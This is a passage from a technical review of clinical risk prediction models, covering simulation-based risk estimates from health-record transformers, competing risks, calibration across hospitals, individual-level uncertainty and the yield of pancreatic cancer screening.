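A simulated death ends that future, so the share of futures in which the disease occurs within the window estimates its cumulative incidence. In the example with a 5% death hazard, the disease would occur in about 144 of every 1,000 futures. This estimate is accurate only if the simulated death rates are realistic, and Delphi-2M's are too low at ages before most participants joined UK Biobank.

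The estimate also has a sampling error. For a true risk p and n simulations, the standard error is:

standard error = √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

If a patient's risk is 1%, an estimate from 100 simulated futures has a standard error of about one percentage point, as large as the risk itself. There is a 37% chance that none of the 100 futures contains the disease, which gives the patient a score of zero. Reducing the error to a tenth of a point takes about 10,000 simulations. Common outcomes need fewer simulations to achieve the same error relative to the risk. For a risk of 10%, 100 simulations give an error of three points, or 30% of the risk.

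Running more simulations reduces only this kind of error. If the model's rates are wrong, the average of a million simulated futures will be wrong too. Van de Wiel criticises Delphi-2M for giving no measure of uncertainty for individual predictions, and the formula above does not provide one.

#### Delphi-2M from age 60

Shmatko and colleagues simulated one future for each of about 63,600 UK Biobank participants, using their records up to age 60. On average, 17% of the simulated diagnoses were correct in the first year and less than 14% after 20 years. When the simulations used only age and sex, 12% to 13% were correct.

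A patient's history therefore adds some information, but a single simulated future is a poor guide to what will happen to that person. Shmatko and colleagues say that chance strongly influences the predictions and that each person has a range of possible outcomes.

The simulations are more accurate for groups than for individuals. Simulated disease rates at ages 70 to 75 were close to the observed ones. A new version of Delphi-2M trained only on simulated histories had an average AUROC of 0.74 on real people, compared with about 0.76 for the original, so the simulated histories keep most of the patterns needed to predict disease.

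The test from age 60, however, included only people with disease records both before and after 60. It left out anyone who stayed healthy after 60, so it can't show whether the model simulates enough healthy futures.

#### Ten days instead of 154

A simulation must also cover the right amount of time. *FlatASCEND* (Sainsbury, Dong and Karwath, 2026) describes a model that generates laboratory results, drugs, vital signs and diagnoses. The model predicts the time before each event with a distribution that allows for many events at the same moment and a few long intervals.

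The team generated 200 tokens for each of 200 patients and compared them with what came next in the real records. In intensive care, the generated futures covered a median of three days and the real ones four. For outpatients, the medians were 10 days and 154 days.

The model produced too few gaps of more than 30 days. Its median gap was about right, at 0.14 days against 0.11 in the real data, and a standard measure of overlap between the two distributions was 0.993 out of 1. Both figures mostly reflect short gaps, which are far more numerous. The mean gap shows the problem better, at 7.2 days against 15.6.

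These outpatient futures would be poorly suited to estimating a one-year risk. Most would end long before the year was over if generation stopped after 200 tokens, but if it continued, the model might generate far too many events within the year and overestimate the risk.

During part of its training, FlatASCEND continues sequences from its own output. The team blocked death tokens in these continuations to stop the sequences from ending early. Blocking them could make simulated deaths less reliable.

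Sainsbury and colleagues also compared FlatASCEND with two simple generators. One drew events at random according to how common they were, and the other drew each event based only on the previous one. Both matched or beat FlatASCEND on most measures of overall realism, including the timing of events. Sainsbury and colleagues conclude that such measures cannot show whether a model has learned anything about individual patients.

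### How Comet turns simulations into risks

Comet is the largest test of risk by simulation so far. Waxler and colleagues trained three versions, the largest with a billion parameters, on the records of 118 million patients in Epic's Cosmos database. Each simulation usually runs for up to 2,000 tokens. The software tracks the date by adding up the time tokens, using a midpoint for each, so a "3–6 months" token counts as about 4.2 months.

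Some simulations use up their tokens before the prediction window ends. Waxler and colleagues therefore calculate the risk as:

risk = (simulations with the event in the window) ÷ (simulations with the event in the window + simulations that reached the end of the window without it)

A simulation that stops early is included in the estimate if it already contains the event and excluded if it does not. This is the same mistake as excluding real patients who leave early without an event. Suppose the true two-year risk is 10% and 40 of 100 simulations stop after one year. Six of the 60 complete simulations contain the event, as do two of the 40 short ones. The other 38 short ones are excluded, so the estimated risk is 8 ÷ 62, or 12.9%.

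That calculation assumes that simulations stop early at random. But simulated futures with many hospital visits use up their tokens fastest, so the simulations that stop early tend to be those of sicker patients. If many of these simulations would have included the event later, the estimate could be too low instead.

For new diseases within two years, the team tried up to two more times to reach the end of the window, which should reduce the problem. For complications of diabetes, high blood pressure and high cholesterol, they instead describe discarding every simulation that stopped early, whether or not the event had occurred. They acknowledge that they did not explicitly account for censoring in the real or simulated records, and that future versions should always reach the end of the window.

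Comet's published vocabulary list has no token for death, so a training record that ends because the patient died looks like one that ends because the data stop. The model therefore has no direct way to simulate a patient who dies before developing the disease, and its risk estimates for old and sick patients probably resemble the 18.1% in the first example more than the 14.4%. Waxler and colleagues do not test this.

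The number of simulations also affects how Comet ranks patients. With 60 simulations, a patient with a true risk of 1% has a 55% chance of scoring zero, and one with a true risk of 3% has a 16% chance, so many patients with different risks get the same score. In the team's tests, performance improved with more simulations and began to level off at about 64. Predictions of new diseases were the most sensitive to the number of simulations.

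This may explain why the largest Comet model had mixed results in predicting new diseases. It had a higher AUROC than the best task-specific model in only one of six cases. It had a higher area under the precision-recall curve, which depends more on the patients with the highest scores, in all six.

Across 78 tasks, Comet generally matched or outperformed models built for a single purpose. For readmission within 30 days, its AUROC was 0.770, compared with 0.717. It did worse on every diagnosis task for patients treated for high cholesterol, and Waxler and colleagues do not know why. The strongest competitor was usually a decision-tree method given only counts of each token. This method generally beat a transformer the team trained from scratch for the same task, so Comet's advantage seems to come more from its pretraining than from the transformer design.

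### Transformers and simpler methods for competing events

TRACER estimates the hazard of each competing event directly, without simulation. Its attention layers alternate between two directions, first comparing each measurement with its own past values and then comparing different measurements with one another. Ries and Seth tested it on four datasets against Cox regression, which they fitted separately for each event, and several neural networks. These are some of the concordances:

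| Event and database | Cox regression | DeepHit | Dynamic-DeepHit | TRACER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis, MIMIC-IV | 0.580 | 0.625 | 0.759 | 0.816 |
| Death, MIMIC-IV | 0.702 | 0.652 | 0.883 | 0.918 |
| Septicaemia, MIMIC-III | 0.871 | 0.843 | 0.850 | 0.850 |
| Heart attack, MIMIC-III | 0.725 | 0.842 | 0.803 | 0.728 |

Cox regression and DeepHit used a single snapshot of each patient, while Dynamic-DeepHit and TRACER used the whole series of measurements. Measurements in MIMIC-IV were hourly, so most of TRACER's lead over Cox regression on that dataset probably comes from the extra data. Its lead over Dynamic-DeepHit, a recurrent network, is a fairer measure of what the transformer adds.

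On MIMIC-III, an older database from the same hospital, TRACER did not have the highest concordance for any of the five events. Ries and Seth suggest that the latest measurement held most of the useful information there. The dataset was also small, with 2,279 patients and only 62 heart attacks.

TRACER's main strength was the accuracy of its predicted probabilities. For sepsis on MIMIC-IV, its integrated Brier score (lower is better) was 0.111, compared with 0.168 for Cox regression and 0.230 for Dynamic-DeepHit. Dynamic-DeepHit ranked patients much better than Cox regression did but gave less accurate probabilities.

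Discharge from intensive care should be a competing event here, as in SurvBench. The task includes only sepsis and death as competing events and treats the 59% of patients who had neither as censored, after an average of 44 hours.

Ries and Seth did not include Fine and Gray regression, the standard simple method for predicting cumulative incidence. It adapts Cox regression by keeping people in the comparison group after they have had the competing event and treating them as people who will never have the event of interest.

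Benitez-Aurioles, Ramirez Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Development and evaluation of machine learning algorithms*, did test it against a random forest and DeepHit. They used records from about a million UK patients who had just received a first opioid prescription for non-cancer pain. The models predicted opioid-related death within two years. There were 1,226 such deaths and 52,665 from other causes, so competing deaths were 43 times as common.

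The team then tested the models on 337,015 patients from practices that used different software:

| Model | AUROC, development data | AUROC, new practices | Predicted ÷ observed deaths at 6 months | Predicted ÷ observed deaths at 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine and Gray | 0.843 | 0.818 | 7.6 | 4.5 |
| Random forest | 0.844 | 0.815 | 3.8 | 2.8 |
| DeepHit | 0.821 | 0.814 | 2.9 | 2.2 |

Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues give weak evidence for their conclusion that Fine and Gray regression ranked patients best in the new practices and that this shows regression is stable. The three models' AUROCs differ by at most 0.004, while the confidence interval for Fine and Gray alone runs from 0.759 to 0.876. The interval is wide because only 293 of the new patients had an opioid-related death. Fine and Gray also gave the least accurate probabilities of the three, predicting more than seven times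 as many deaths at six months as occurred.

Competing deaths explain very little of that error. About 5% of patients died of other causes over the two years, so treating those deaths as censored would have raised the average predicted risk by only about 3%, from 0.120% to roughly 0.123%. The effect would be larger for the oldest patients, but even the best-calibrated model predicted more than twice as many opioid deaths as occurred.

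The team left out transformers because it considered them less mature for this kind of prediction. As a result, neither study compares a transformer with Fine and Gray regression on the same patients.

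## Whether the percentages hold for other patients and hospitals

The opioid study showed that a model can rank patients in new practices well and still give them percentages that are far too high. A hospital therefore has to check the percentages separately.

### Checking calibration at a stated horizon

The simplest check compares totals at the end of the prediction window:

observed-to-expected ratio = observed risk ÷ average predicted risk

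A ratio of observed to predicted events of 1 means the model is right on average, and a ratio of 0.5 means it predicts twice as many events as occur. People who leave early can distort this ratio. In the earlier example, where half of 1,000 people leave at year five, a perfect model predicts 181 events but the records contain only 138, so the ratio is 0.76 and the model appears to overestimate risk. Researchers avoid this by estimating the observed risk with a method that accounts for incomplete follow-up. If the model predicts cumulative incidence, they also have to treat death as a competing event.

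The calibration slope tests whether the predictions are too spread out. Researchers convert each predicted risk p to log-odds, log(p ÷ (1 − p)), and fit this equation to what happened:

log-odds of the event = a + b × log-odds of the prediction

For a well-calibrated model, a is 0 and the slope b is 1. If a is 0 and b is 0.5, people given a predicted risk of 90% have a true risk of 75%, and those given 10% have a true risk of 25%. Slopes below 1 are typical of models that fit chance patterns in their training data.

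A calibration curve shows at which levels of risk a model's predictions are too high or too low. Researchers sort people by predicted risk, divide them into groups, often ten, and plot each group's observed risk against its average prediction. The region around the treatment threshold matters most, but it may contain only one or two points.

### A town with half the disease

Suppose a model gives 1,000 people in one town a five-year risk of 2% and another 1,000 people there a risk of 10%, and both figures are correct. In a second town, the patients' records look the same, but the disease is half as common in each group, so the true risks are 1% and 5%. The model still gives 2% and 10%, so it predicts 120 cases in the second town when only 60 occur.

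The AUROC is similar in the two towns, 0.68 in the first and 0.67 in the second, because the same kind of people have the higher risk in both. A clinic that treats everyone with a predicted risk above 7.5% would treat 1,000 people in the second town whose true risk is 5%.

Recalibration corrects the percentages without retraining the model. The simplest version adds the same constant to everyone's log-odds. Here the constant is −0.74, which turns 10% into 5.0% and 2% into 1.0%. If the slope is also wrong, researchers estimate both a and b from local data, a method called Platt scaling. They can also fit a flexible curve. As long as the curve always rises, these methods keep the patients in the same order, so the AUROC stays the same.

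Recalibration requires local outcomes over the whole prediction window, which for a ten-year score means ten years of follow-up. It also requires enough events, because with only 60, the observed-to-expected ratio has a margin of error of about ±25%.

Recalibration also requires outcomes to be recorded the same way in both towns. If the disease is equally common in the second town but doctors there record half as many of the cases, the original 10% was the correct risk of disease, while the recalibrated score gives the probability of a recorded diagnosis.

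### Delphi-2M in Denmark

Shmatko and colleagues tested Delphi-2M, without retraining or adjusting it, on the records of all 1.93 million people living in Denmark who were aged 50 to 80 on 1 January 2016. They used the same design as in the UK forward test, with a one-year gap, so they counted new diagnoses made in 2017. The average AUROC was 0.67, compared with 0.69 in the UK.

The drop is small given that the Danish registers had no information on smoking, alcohol or body mass, and that the team had to translate all diagnoses from before 1995 from an older coding system. Diseases that were easy to predict in the UK were usually easy to predict in Denmark too (correlation 0.76).

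A model can have an AUROC of 0.67 even if all its predicted rates are twice the Danish rates. There is reason to expect errors, because UK Biobank combines hospital data with general-practice records and participants' own reports, while the Danish diagnoses come from hospitals. A condition that general practitioners usually diagnose will therefore appear less often in the Danish records, even if it is equally common in both countries.

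The model's calibration in the UK does not show whether its percentages hold for other patients and hospitals, and the UK check was itself fairly coarse. Shmatko and colleagues grouped the predicted rates into bins running from one in a million up to 1. On a logarithmic axis covering that range, a prediction of double the correct rate is only a twentieth of the axis's length away from the correct line.

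### Learning where the records came from

Some of the patterns Delphi-2M learned come from how UK Biobank collected its data. Not every source was available for every participant and period. If a participant's hospital records are missing, all diagnoses made only in hospital are missing too.

The model's predicted rates depend partly on whether a person has hospital data. Hospitals make 93% of septicaemia diagnoses, and the predicted rate of septicaemia is eight times as high in people with other hospital data as in those without. For diseases found only in hospital records, the predicted rate is on average ten times higher in people with other hospital entries. The model has no token for the source of an entry, but it can infer the source from codes that mostly come from hospitals.

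Part of the difference is real, because people who have been in hospital tend to be sicker. Shmatko and colleagues accept this but conclude that some of the associations are artefacts of incomplete data.

The artefact can make a healthy person's predicted risk too low. Suppose 1,000 people have no hospital codes, 600 because their hospital data are missing and 400 because they have never been admitted. If everyone's true risk of septicaemia is 0.2% a year, an average of two cases occur each year, but only 0.8 appear in the data. The model therefore learns a rate of 0.08%. At a hospital with complete records, it would predict 0.08% for anyone who has never been admitted, less than half their true risk.

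#### Who volunteered

UK Biobank's participants are more often white British than the general population, and on average they are wealthier, better educated and healthier. Recruitment was also limited by age. In the data, white participants have lower rates of disease, and more deprived participants have more diagnoses. Delphi-2M reproduces both trends, although its inputs include neither ethnicity nor deprivation. It must infer these from the diagnoses, lifestyle measures and sex that it does use.

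Shmatko and colleagues checked for unequal performance by calculating each disease's AUROC separately by subgroup and testing whether the differences were larger than chance would explain. They left out any combination of age bracket and sex with fewer than six cases, which removed many diseases in the smaller ethnic groups. AUROC also measures only how well a model ranks people by risk, so the test would not detect a model that ranked Black and white participants equally well but underestimated the risk in one of the groups.

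### Blood clots in people with cancer

In *A deep learning model to dynamically predict cancer-associated thromboembolism*, He, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested a transformer on later patients and on patients in a different health system. The model estimates the risk of a clot in the veins or lungs for people starting drug treatment for cancer. The team developed it using data from US veterans who began treatment between 2011 and 2020. It predicts risk over the next three months, first at the start of treatment and again three, six and nine months later. Its inputs include diagnosis codes and blood tests up to the time of each prediction.

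These are the AUROCs, with the number of patients who had a clot in brackets:

| Months since treatment began | Veterans treated 2011–2020 | Veterans treated 2021–2022 | Harris Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–3 | 0.68 (480) | 0.65 (132) | 0.68 (378) |
| 3–6 | 0.68 (220) | 0.60 (48) | 0.70 (184) |
| 6–9 | 0.71 (153) | 0.76 (16) | 0.71 (93) |
| 9–12 | 0.77 (101) | 0.76 (17) | 0.74 (66) |

Harris Health serves the Houston area, and its patients were very different from the veterans. Their median age was 55 rather than 67, women made up 57% rather than 5%, and about half were Hispanic. The model ranked them about as well as it ranked veterans. Among the women, the AUROC rose from 0.69 in the first quarter to 0.77 in the last. These results are good evidence that the ranking transfers. The team had made transfer easier by using broad disease categories and recording each blood test only as low,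 normal, high or unknown.

The test on later veterans is much weaker. It included only 16 clots, so its AUROC of 0.76 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.62 to 0.90. He et al. also excluded patients who waited more than four months for treatment, because the pandemic had caused unusual delays. A hospital using the model in 2021 would have had to score those patients too.

The transformer had a higher AUROC than an older score, EHR-CAT, whose AUROC ranged from 0.61 to 0.65. The transformer also found more of the clots, partly because it flagged more people. In the first quarter, it flagged 58% of patients and found 82% of the clots, while EHR-CAT flagged 48% and found 74%.

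The model's raw outputs were far too high for ordinary patients because the team had trained it on roughly equal numbers of people with and without clots. The team corrected the outputs by fitting a flexible curve to data from a separate set of veterans. The corrected percentages were well calibrated, even after the team accounted for deaths, which were almost three times as common as clots in the first quarter.

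He and colleagues list calibration plots for the veterans but none for Harris Health. Clots were 30% more common at Harris Health than among the veterans in the first quarter and 39% more common in the second. If the model gives Harris patients the same average risk as veterans, its percentages are too low for them. The model may partly adjust for the difference, since the patients' cancers and blood tests also differ, but the AUROCs can't show whether it does.

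### Better ranking without better percentages

Lübberstedt and colleagues built a transformer that predicts complications of myeloma and ovarian cancer from blood tests, and compared its calibration with that of logistic regression and a decision-tree method. These two simpler methods used counts of how many results fell into each range, without the order or timing of the results. The transformer ranked patients better for six of eight groups of outcomes and about equally well for the other two.

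The team then applied Platt scaling to all three models, using a separate set of patients. After that, the transformer still ranked patients better than the other two models, but its calibration curve closely overlapped theirs, and all three slightly overestimated the highest risks.

A model that gives every patient the average risk is perfectly calibrated but useless, because it cannot distinguish between patients. A model that ranks patients better should be able to give more of them very high or very low risks while staying calibrated. Here all three models predicted a similar range of risks, so the transformer did little to separate patients further.

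Some of the transformer's gains in ranking are also uncertain. The largest was for myelodysplastic syndromes, a group of bone marrow disorders, where its AUROC was 0.71 against 0.60 for logistic regression. But there were only 21 cases, and the transformer's confidence interval ran from 0.58 to 0.83. The next largest gain was for fungal infections, at 0.75 against 0.66 for the decision-tree method. However, 47 of the 52 cases included candidiasis, and logistic regression reached 0.73 for that infection alone. It scored 0.50 for the whole group, possibly because the group score takes the highest risk predicted for any fungal infection, including very rare ones.

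Part of the transformer's ability to rank patients by risk also comes from distinguishing the two cancers. Its AUROC for metastatic disease was 0.73 across all patients, but 0.61 for those with myeloma and 0.64 for those with ovarian cancer.

Lübberstedt and colleagues tested the model on MIMIC-IV and an American myeloma registry without recalibrating it. In the Munich test data, a bacterial infection was coded within two years in 26% of cases, compared with about 9% in MIMIC-IV. Deaths followed in 12% of cases in Munich and 29% in MIMIC-IV. Percentages that fit the Munich patients would therefore probably be too high for infections in MIMIC-IV and too low for deaths.

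The ranking of patients by infection risk also failed to transfer, with the AUROC falling from 0.66 to 0.56. Coding rules probably contribute to both problems, because coding the pathogen is compulsory in one country and optional in the other. Lübberstedt and colleagues say they cannot separate the effects of coding from real differences between the patients.

### How certain one patient's risk is

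The thrombosis model's AUROC in the first quarter is 0.68, with a confidence interval of 0.66 to 0.70. The interval measures how much the AUROC might change with a different sample of test patients, not how far one patient's predicted risk of 4% might be from the truth. Testing the model on more people would narrow the interval without making that prediction more reliable.

Riley, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models*, argue that developers should also report the uncertainty of each person's risk. CRASH, a tool for people with a traumatic brain injury, does this. For a hypothetical 54-year-old, it gives a 59% risk of death or severe disability within six months, with an interval from 47.7% to 69.3%. The interval reflects how much the estimate could change if the developers had used a different sample of the same size. Every value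 in this interval is a high risk, so the uncertainty may not matter. A doctor could conclude very little from an interval of 8% to 89%.

The uncertainty can even change the best single estimate. Riley and colleagues describe a man who would choose a prostate biopsy if his risk of cancer were at least 5%. The fitted equation gives him a risk of 5.1%, but the average over many refitted versions of the model is 4.7%, which is below his threshold.

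#### Models that disagree about the same person

In *Stability of clinical prediction models developed using statistical or machine learning methods*, Riley and Collins (2023) distinguish four levels of stability, from the population's average risk to one person's risk. They found that individual risk estimates often varied considerably when models were developed from small datasets, and that this instability eventually leads to poor calibration in new patients.

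A patient's estimated risk also varies with the kind of model used. *Prediction models developed using artificial intelligence* (Yusufujiang, Andaur Navarro and colleagues, 2026) fitted five kinds of model to the same 6,087 people with a suspected clot in a leg vein, using the same six facts about each person. The AUROCs ranged only from 0.81 to 0.84, but one patient's estimated risk was 3% from a random forest, 36% from logistic regression and 37% from a neural network.

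The random forest was poorly calibrated, which explains some of that gap. But the models with the highest AUROC also disagreed near the 2% threshold that doctors use to rule out a clot. For another patient, two of them gave a risk of about 1% and the third gave 2.8%. At the 2% threshold, logistic regression detected 98% of the clots and the neural network detected 82%.

The figures reported by Yusufujiang and colleagues imply that, among people whose risk of a clot the neural network put below 2%, about 5% had one. Unless the team applied the 2% threshold differently from how they describe it, the network was poorly calibrated in the range where doctors would use it, although they call it well calibrated across the range of predictions.

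Models trained with the same method on the same data can still predict different risks for the same person. Training a neural network starts from random numbers, and *Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare* (2026) shows that changing only these numbers changes the risks predicted for individuals. In simulated data and in records of heart attack patients, the effect was larger for neural networks than for logistic regression. The resulting decisions changed mostly for people close to the treatment threshold.

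These experiments used small models and at most a few thousand training patients, so the results may not apply to a transformer trained on millions of records. In the laboratory study, Lübberstedt and colleagues trained five versions of a smaller transformer on overlapping sets of patients and averaged their outputs. Without averaging, the median AUROC across diagnoses fell from 0.740 to about 0.703. Averaging helps only if the versions disagree, so a patient's predicted risk must have depended noticeably on which version produced it. This evidence is indirect; a direct test would be to retrain a model many times and report the range of predicted risks for each patient.

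Two models can give the same patient different risks and both be perfectly calibrated, because each gives the correct risk for the information it uses. For example, a model that uses only age might give 100 people a risk of 10%, while a model that also uses blood tests gives 50 of them a risk of 5% and the other 50 a risk of 15%.

#### What conformal methods guarantee

Conformal methods turn any model's predictions into sets of possible outcomes that contain the actual outcome at a guaranteed rate. For a 90% guarantee, developers might set aside 999 patients with known outcomes. Each patient's error score is 1 minus the probability the model gave to the actual outcome. The developers take the 900th-lowest score as the limit. A new patient's set then contains every outcome whose error score would be within the limit. It can be "event", "no event", both or occasionally neither.

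If the new patient comes from the same population as the 999 patients, the set will contain the true outcome at least 90% of the time. This holds no matter how poor the model is, but a poor model will often produce sets that contain both outcomes.

The 90% is an average over all patients. If only 2% of people have the event, a method that predicts "no event" for everyone is right 98% of the time but misses every case. Developers can instead require 90% separately for people with and without the event, though more prediction sets will then usually contain both outcomes. Neither version guarantees 90% for a particular kind of patient, such as women over 80 with diabetes.

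Unlike the CRASH interval, a prediction set does not give a range for a patient's risk. Its guarantee no longer holds if the model is used at a hospital with different patients. The basic method also requires the outcome of every held-out patient, so it must be adjusted when some of them are censored.

### Changes in coding, tests and treatment

Percentages can also become wrong at the hospital where developers built the model. The laboratory study covers 2000 to 2026, and Lübberstedt and colleagues note that test methods, treatments and coding practices changed during that time. If a new creatinine test reads 10% higher than the old one, patients will appear to have worse kidney function from the day the laboratory switches.

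New treatments change patients' risks. PARP inhibitors, cancer drugs that can damage bone marrow, became routine first-line treatment for ovarian cancer only in the last five to seven years of the study. Bone marrow disorders take years to develop, so the model has probably learned mostly from the effects of older platinum drugs. It receives no information about treatment, so it can't adjust a woman's estimated risk for the drug she has had.

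Lübberstedt and colleagues divided their patients into training and test sets without separating them by date, so both sets contain the same mixture of old and new practice. The results therefore can't show how the model would perform on next year's patients. Training on earlier years and testing on the most recent ones would give a better idea of this. Shmatko and colleagues tested Delphi-2M on later years and found no substantial shift in diagnostic patterns in UK Biobank. Their Danish test stops before the national hospital register changed format around 2019, so it does not cover the newer records.

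In the thrombosis study, the share of veterans who had a clot in the first three months of treatment rose from 3.0% in the earlier group to 4.0% in the later group, but the share who had one in months six to nine fell from 1.2% to 0.6%. In the later group, 16 patients had a clot in months six to nine, compared with about 31 expected at the earlier rate. Adding the same constant to every prediction would make the predictions for one of these periods worse, so each period would need its own correction.

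A hospital can watch for such changes by calculating the observed-to-expected ratio every few months. It can check each of the thrombosis model's predictions after three months. But with a ten-year score, it would not learn until 2036 whether its 2026 predictions were right, and treatment will have changed again by then. If a model outputs risk as a curve over time, the hospital can check it earlier by comparing the first year of the curve with the first year of outcomes. Even an early check becomes harder to interpret once doctors act on the scores, because successful treatment also lowers the number of observed events.

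## Using a risk score to diagnose, screen or raise an alarm

A risk score can give accurate percentages and still be used for the wrong task. *Artificial Intelligence in Pancreatic Cancer*, a 2026 review, separates four tasks that researchers often confuse. Risk enrichment means finding a group whose risk is high enough to justify a test. Screening means giving that group the test, early detection means finding disease before it causes symptoms, and diagnosis means confirming the disease. A score calculated from old records can help with risk enrichment, but the other three tasks require someone to examine the patient.

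### Disease now and a diagnosis later

Suppose 1,000 people have no diagnosis of diabetes, but 20 of them already have the disease. Doctors diagnose 10 of the 20 over the next year. Over ten years, they diagnose all 20, plus 70 others who develop diabetes later.

Although 2% of people have diabetes today, a perfectly calibrated score would average 1% for a one-year window and 9% for a ten-year window. The one-year score reflects only diagnoses of people who are already ill, and it is too low because doctors overlook half of them that year. The ten-year score is too high because 70 of the 90 diagnoses per 1,000 people are of diabetes that has not started yet.

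A model with a short window therefore mostly detects disease that is already present and doctors are about to find, even if its developers call the output a prediction. Whether a model detects current disease or predicts future disease affects what a doctor should do. A blood test today would find the 20 people who are ill. The other 70 would get a normal result and need prevention or another test in a few years.

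### One blood test against Delphi-2M

For diabetes, Shmatko and colleagues also compared Delphi-2M with a single blood marker, HbA1c. They used the value measured when each participant joined UK Biobank directly as a score, and counted diabetes diagnoses over the next five years. They report that HbA1c ranked people better than Delphi-2M did, both for the next diagnosis and for windows of up to 24 months.

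The comparison favours HbA1c because doctors use the same test to diagnose diabetes, so a participant who already had a diabetic result at recruitment could receive the diagnosis soon afterwards. But doctors also have to choose between the score and the blood test in practice, and the blood test is cheap. A high score from Delphi-2M is a reason to order the test, but a low score is a poor reason to skip it. Shmatko and colleagues suggest that such models may be useful additions to current diagnostic methods rather than replacements.

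HbA1c is much less informative about future diabetes in people whose result is normal. *Artificial intelligence-enhanced electrocardiography for the prediction of future type 2 diabetes mellitus* describes a model that estimates diabetes risk from an electrocardiogram. Among 9,244 patients with HbA1c below 5.7%, the blood test had a concordance of 0.527 for later diabetes, barely better than chance, while the electrocardiogram model had a concordance of 0.642. HbA1c ranked these patients poorly because their values were all similar. A score based on health records might also help after a normal result, but the comparison with Delphi-2M did not test that.

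### One million people and 1,000 cancers

Pancreatic cancer has no equivalent of HbA1c, so a screening programme would have to scan the people a model flags. Suppose a model scores one million people, 1,000 of whom will receive a diagnosis within the window. It flags half of them (a sensitivity of 50%) and 1% of everyone else (a specificity of 99%).

| | Cancer within the window | No cancer | Total |
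|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 500 | 9,990 | 10,490 |
| Not flagged | 500 | 989,010 | 989,510 |

The positive predictive value is 500 ÷ 10,490, or 4.8%. There are about 20 false alarms for each cancer detected, because healthy people greatly outnumber people with cancer. Finding every cancer would raise the predictive value only to 9.1%. Cutting the false alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% of healthy people, with sensitivity still at 50%, would raise it to 33%.

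If researchers tested the same model on 1,000 people with cancer and 1,000 without, it would flag 500 of the first group and 10 of the second. The predictive value would be 98%.

*The Efficacy of Electronic Health Record-Based Artificial Intelligence Models for Early Detection* (Makiev, Samoylenko and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 19 studies of pancreatic cancer models and found a pooled AUROC of 0.785. One model, a decision-tree method, had a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 89.8% in a sample with 15 controls for every case. About 28% of the people it flagged in that sample would have cancer. The review's table lists a predictive value of 0.07%, which fits a general population where the cancer is hundreds of times rarer than in that sample.

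Most of the general-population studies in the table have predictive values of around 1% or less. The table gives 0.32% for the Danish transformer from 2023, but this looks like an error, since 320 cancers among the 1,000 highest-risk people is 32%. The 32% is much higher than the other values partly because it covers only the highest-risk thousandth of the population.

### Pancreatic cancer among US veterans

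In *Pancreatic cancer risk prediction using deep sequential modeling*, Zheng, Khan and colleagues (2025) added prescriptions to the Danish design. They used the records of 15.9 million US veterans, including 19,426 with pancreatic cancer, and focused on prediction windows of 6, 12 and 36 months. They confirmed each case in a cancer registry because nearly half of the patients with a pancreatic cancer code were not true cases.

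The transformer predicted cancer within 36 months with an AUROC of 0.822 using both diagnoses and prescriptions, 0.789 using diagnoses alone, and 0.763 using prescriptions alone. The models were trained without data from the three months before each cancer diagnosis.

The test group included 987,693 veterans, 1,300 of whom had pancreatic cancer. Among the highest-scoring 1,000 per million, the number of cancers over three years was 115 times what their age, sex and race alone would predict. Among the top 5,000 per million, it was 70 times the predicted number.

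A clinic needs to turn these ratios into numbers of people. Suppose the expected three-year risk for people of the same age, sex and race is 0.1%. The top 1,000 would then include 115 people with cancer, and the top 5,000 would include 350. Extending the programme from 1,000 people to 5,000 would mean scanning 4,000 more people, 235 of them with cancer. The predictive value would be about 6% among the added people, compared with 11.5% among the first 1,000. The real numbers depend on the ages of the people the model picks.

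The yield would probably be lower in a clinic than in this test, because Zheng and colleagues scored each cancer patient at the last four usable points before diagnosis. This introduces the same kind of temporal bias as in the childbirth study.

The timing of diagnoses also limits what the programme could gain. Among the 1,000 highest-risk people, 63% of those who developed cancer were diagnosed within 100 days of the prediction, so a scan would have brought their diagnosis forward by about three months at most. The model is trained on the date of diagnosis, but Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that a pancreatic tumour begins long before then.

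The model also predicted cancer within 12 months less well for Black veterans (AUROC 0.870) than for white veterans (0.901). The ratio of observed to expected cancers among the top 1,000 was lower for Black veterans too, so a programme with a fixed number of scans would benefit them less.

### What follow-up scans would cost and find

In the example with one million people, the programme would scan 10,490 people, or 21 for each of the 500 with cancer. Suppose a scan finds 90% of visible tumours and looks suspicious in 5% of healthy people. The model predicts a diagnosis at some point in the window, and a cancer that doctors would diagnose in 30 months may not be visible today. If all 500 tumours were visible, the scans would find 450 of them. If only half were visible, the scans would find 225. In both cases, about 500 people without cancer would have a suspicious scan. To find the remaining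 tumours, the programme would have to scan people again.

*Implementation of risk prediction models using electronic health data for early detection* (Wu, Luong and colleagues, 2026) reports a small-scale test of such a programme. The team used four earlier models to identify 1,251 people aged 50 to 84 with an estimated risk of at least 1% over 18 months. They offered these people a scan and a blood test for CA19-9, a tumour marker, and repeated both after 18 months.

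Only 102 of the 1,251 people (8.2%) enrolled. Ten needed further examination because of a scan finding, one of them in the kidney, and 18% had a raised CA19-9 at the start. Wu and colleagues consider the burden of incidental findings acceptable. At a risk of 1%, 102 people would include about one cancer, so the pilot was far too small to show whether the scans find tumours earlier. The low enrolment is also a serious problem because, if the risk estimates were right, at least 13 of the 1,251 people would develop cancer and about 12 of those would never have had a scan.

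Scans also find cysts in the pancreas, most of which never become cancer. Kaiser Permanente (2026) notes in a presentation for its researchers that harmless and precancerous cysts can look alike, and that doctors do not know how long or how often to check them. One scan can therefore lead to years of follow-up scans.

Whether a programme is worth its cost depends mainly on its participants' risk. *Economic evaluations of early detection strategies for pancreatic cancer* reviews studies of people with newly diagnosed diabetes, a possible early sign of the cancer. One study found screening cost-effective if their cancer risk was above 1% to 2%. Another found scans likely to be worthwhile only if surgeons could remove at least a quarter of the tumours found. The highest-risk veterans probably meet the first condition, but it is less certain that they meet the second, because doctors were about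 to diagnose most of their cancers anyway.

Most evidence on repeated scans over many years comes from people with inherited risk. *Review of the cost-effectiveness of surveillance for hereditary pancreatic cancer* found that surveillance was cost-effective in six of eight studies, at $50,000 to $100,000 per year of healthy life gained. A study described in *The role of endoscopic ultrasound in the detection of pancreatic lesions* put the minimum lifetime risk for surveillance at 10%. A veteran with a three-year risk of 11% would exceed that minimum, but may be much older and less fit for surgery than someone with an inherited mutation.

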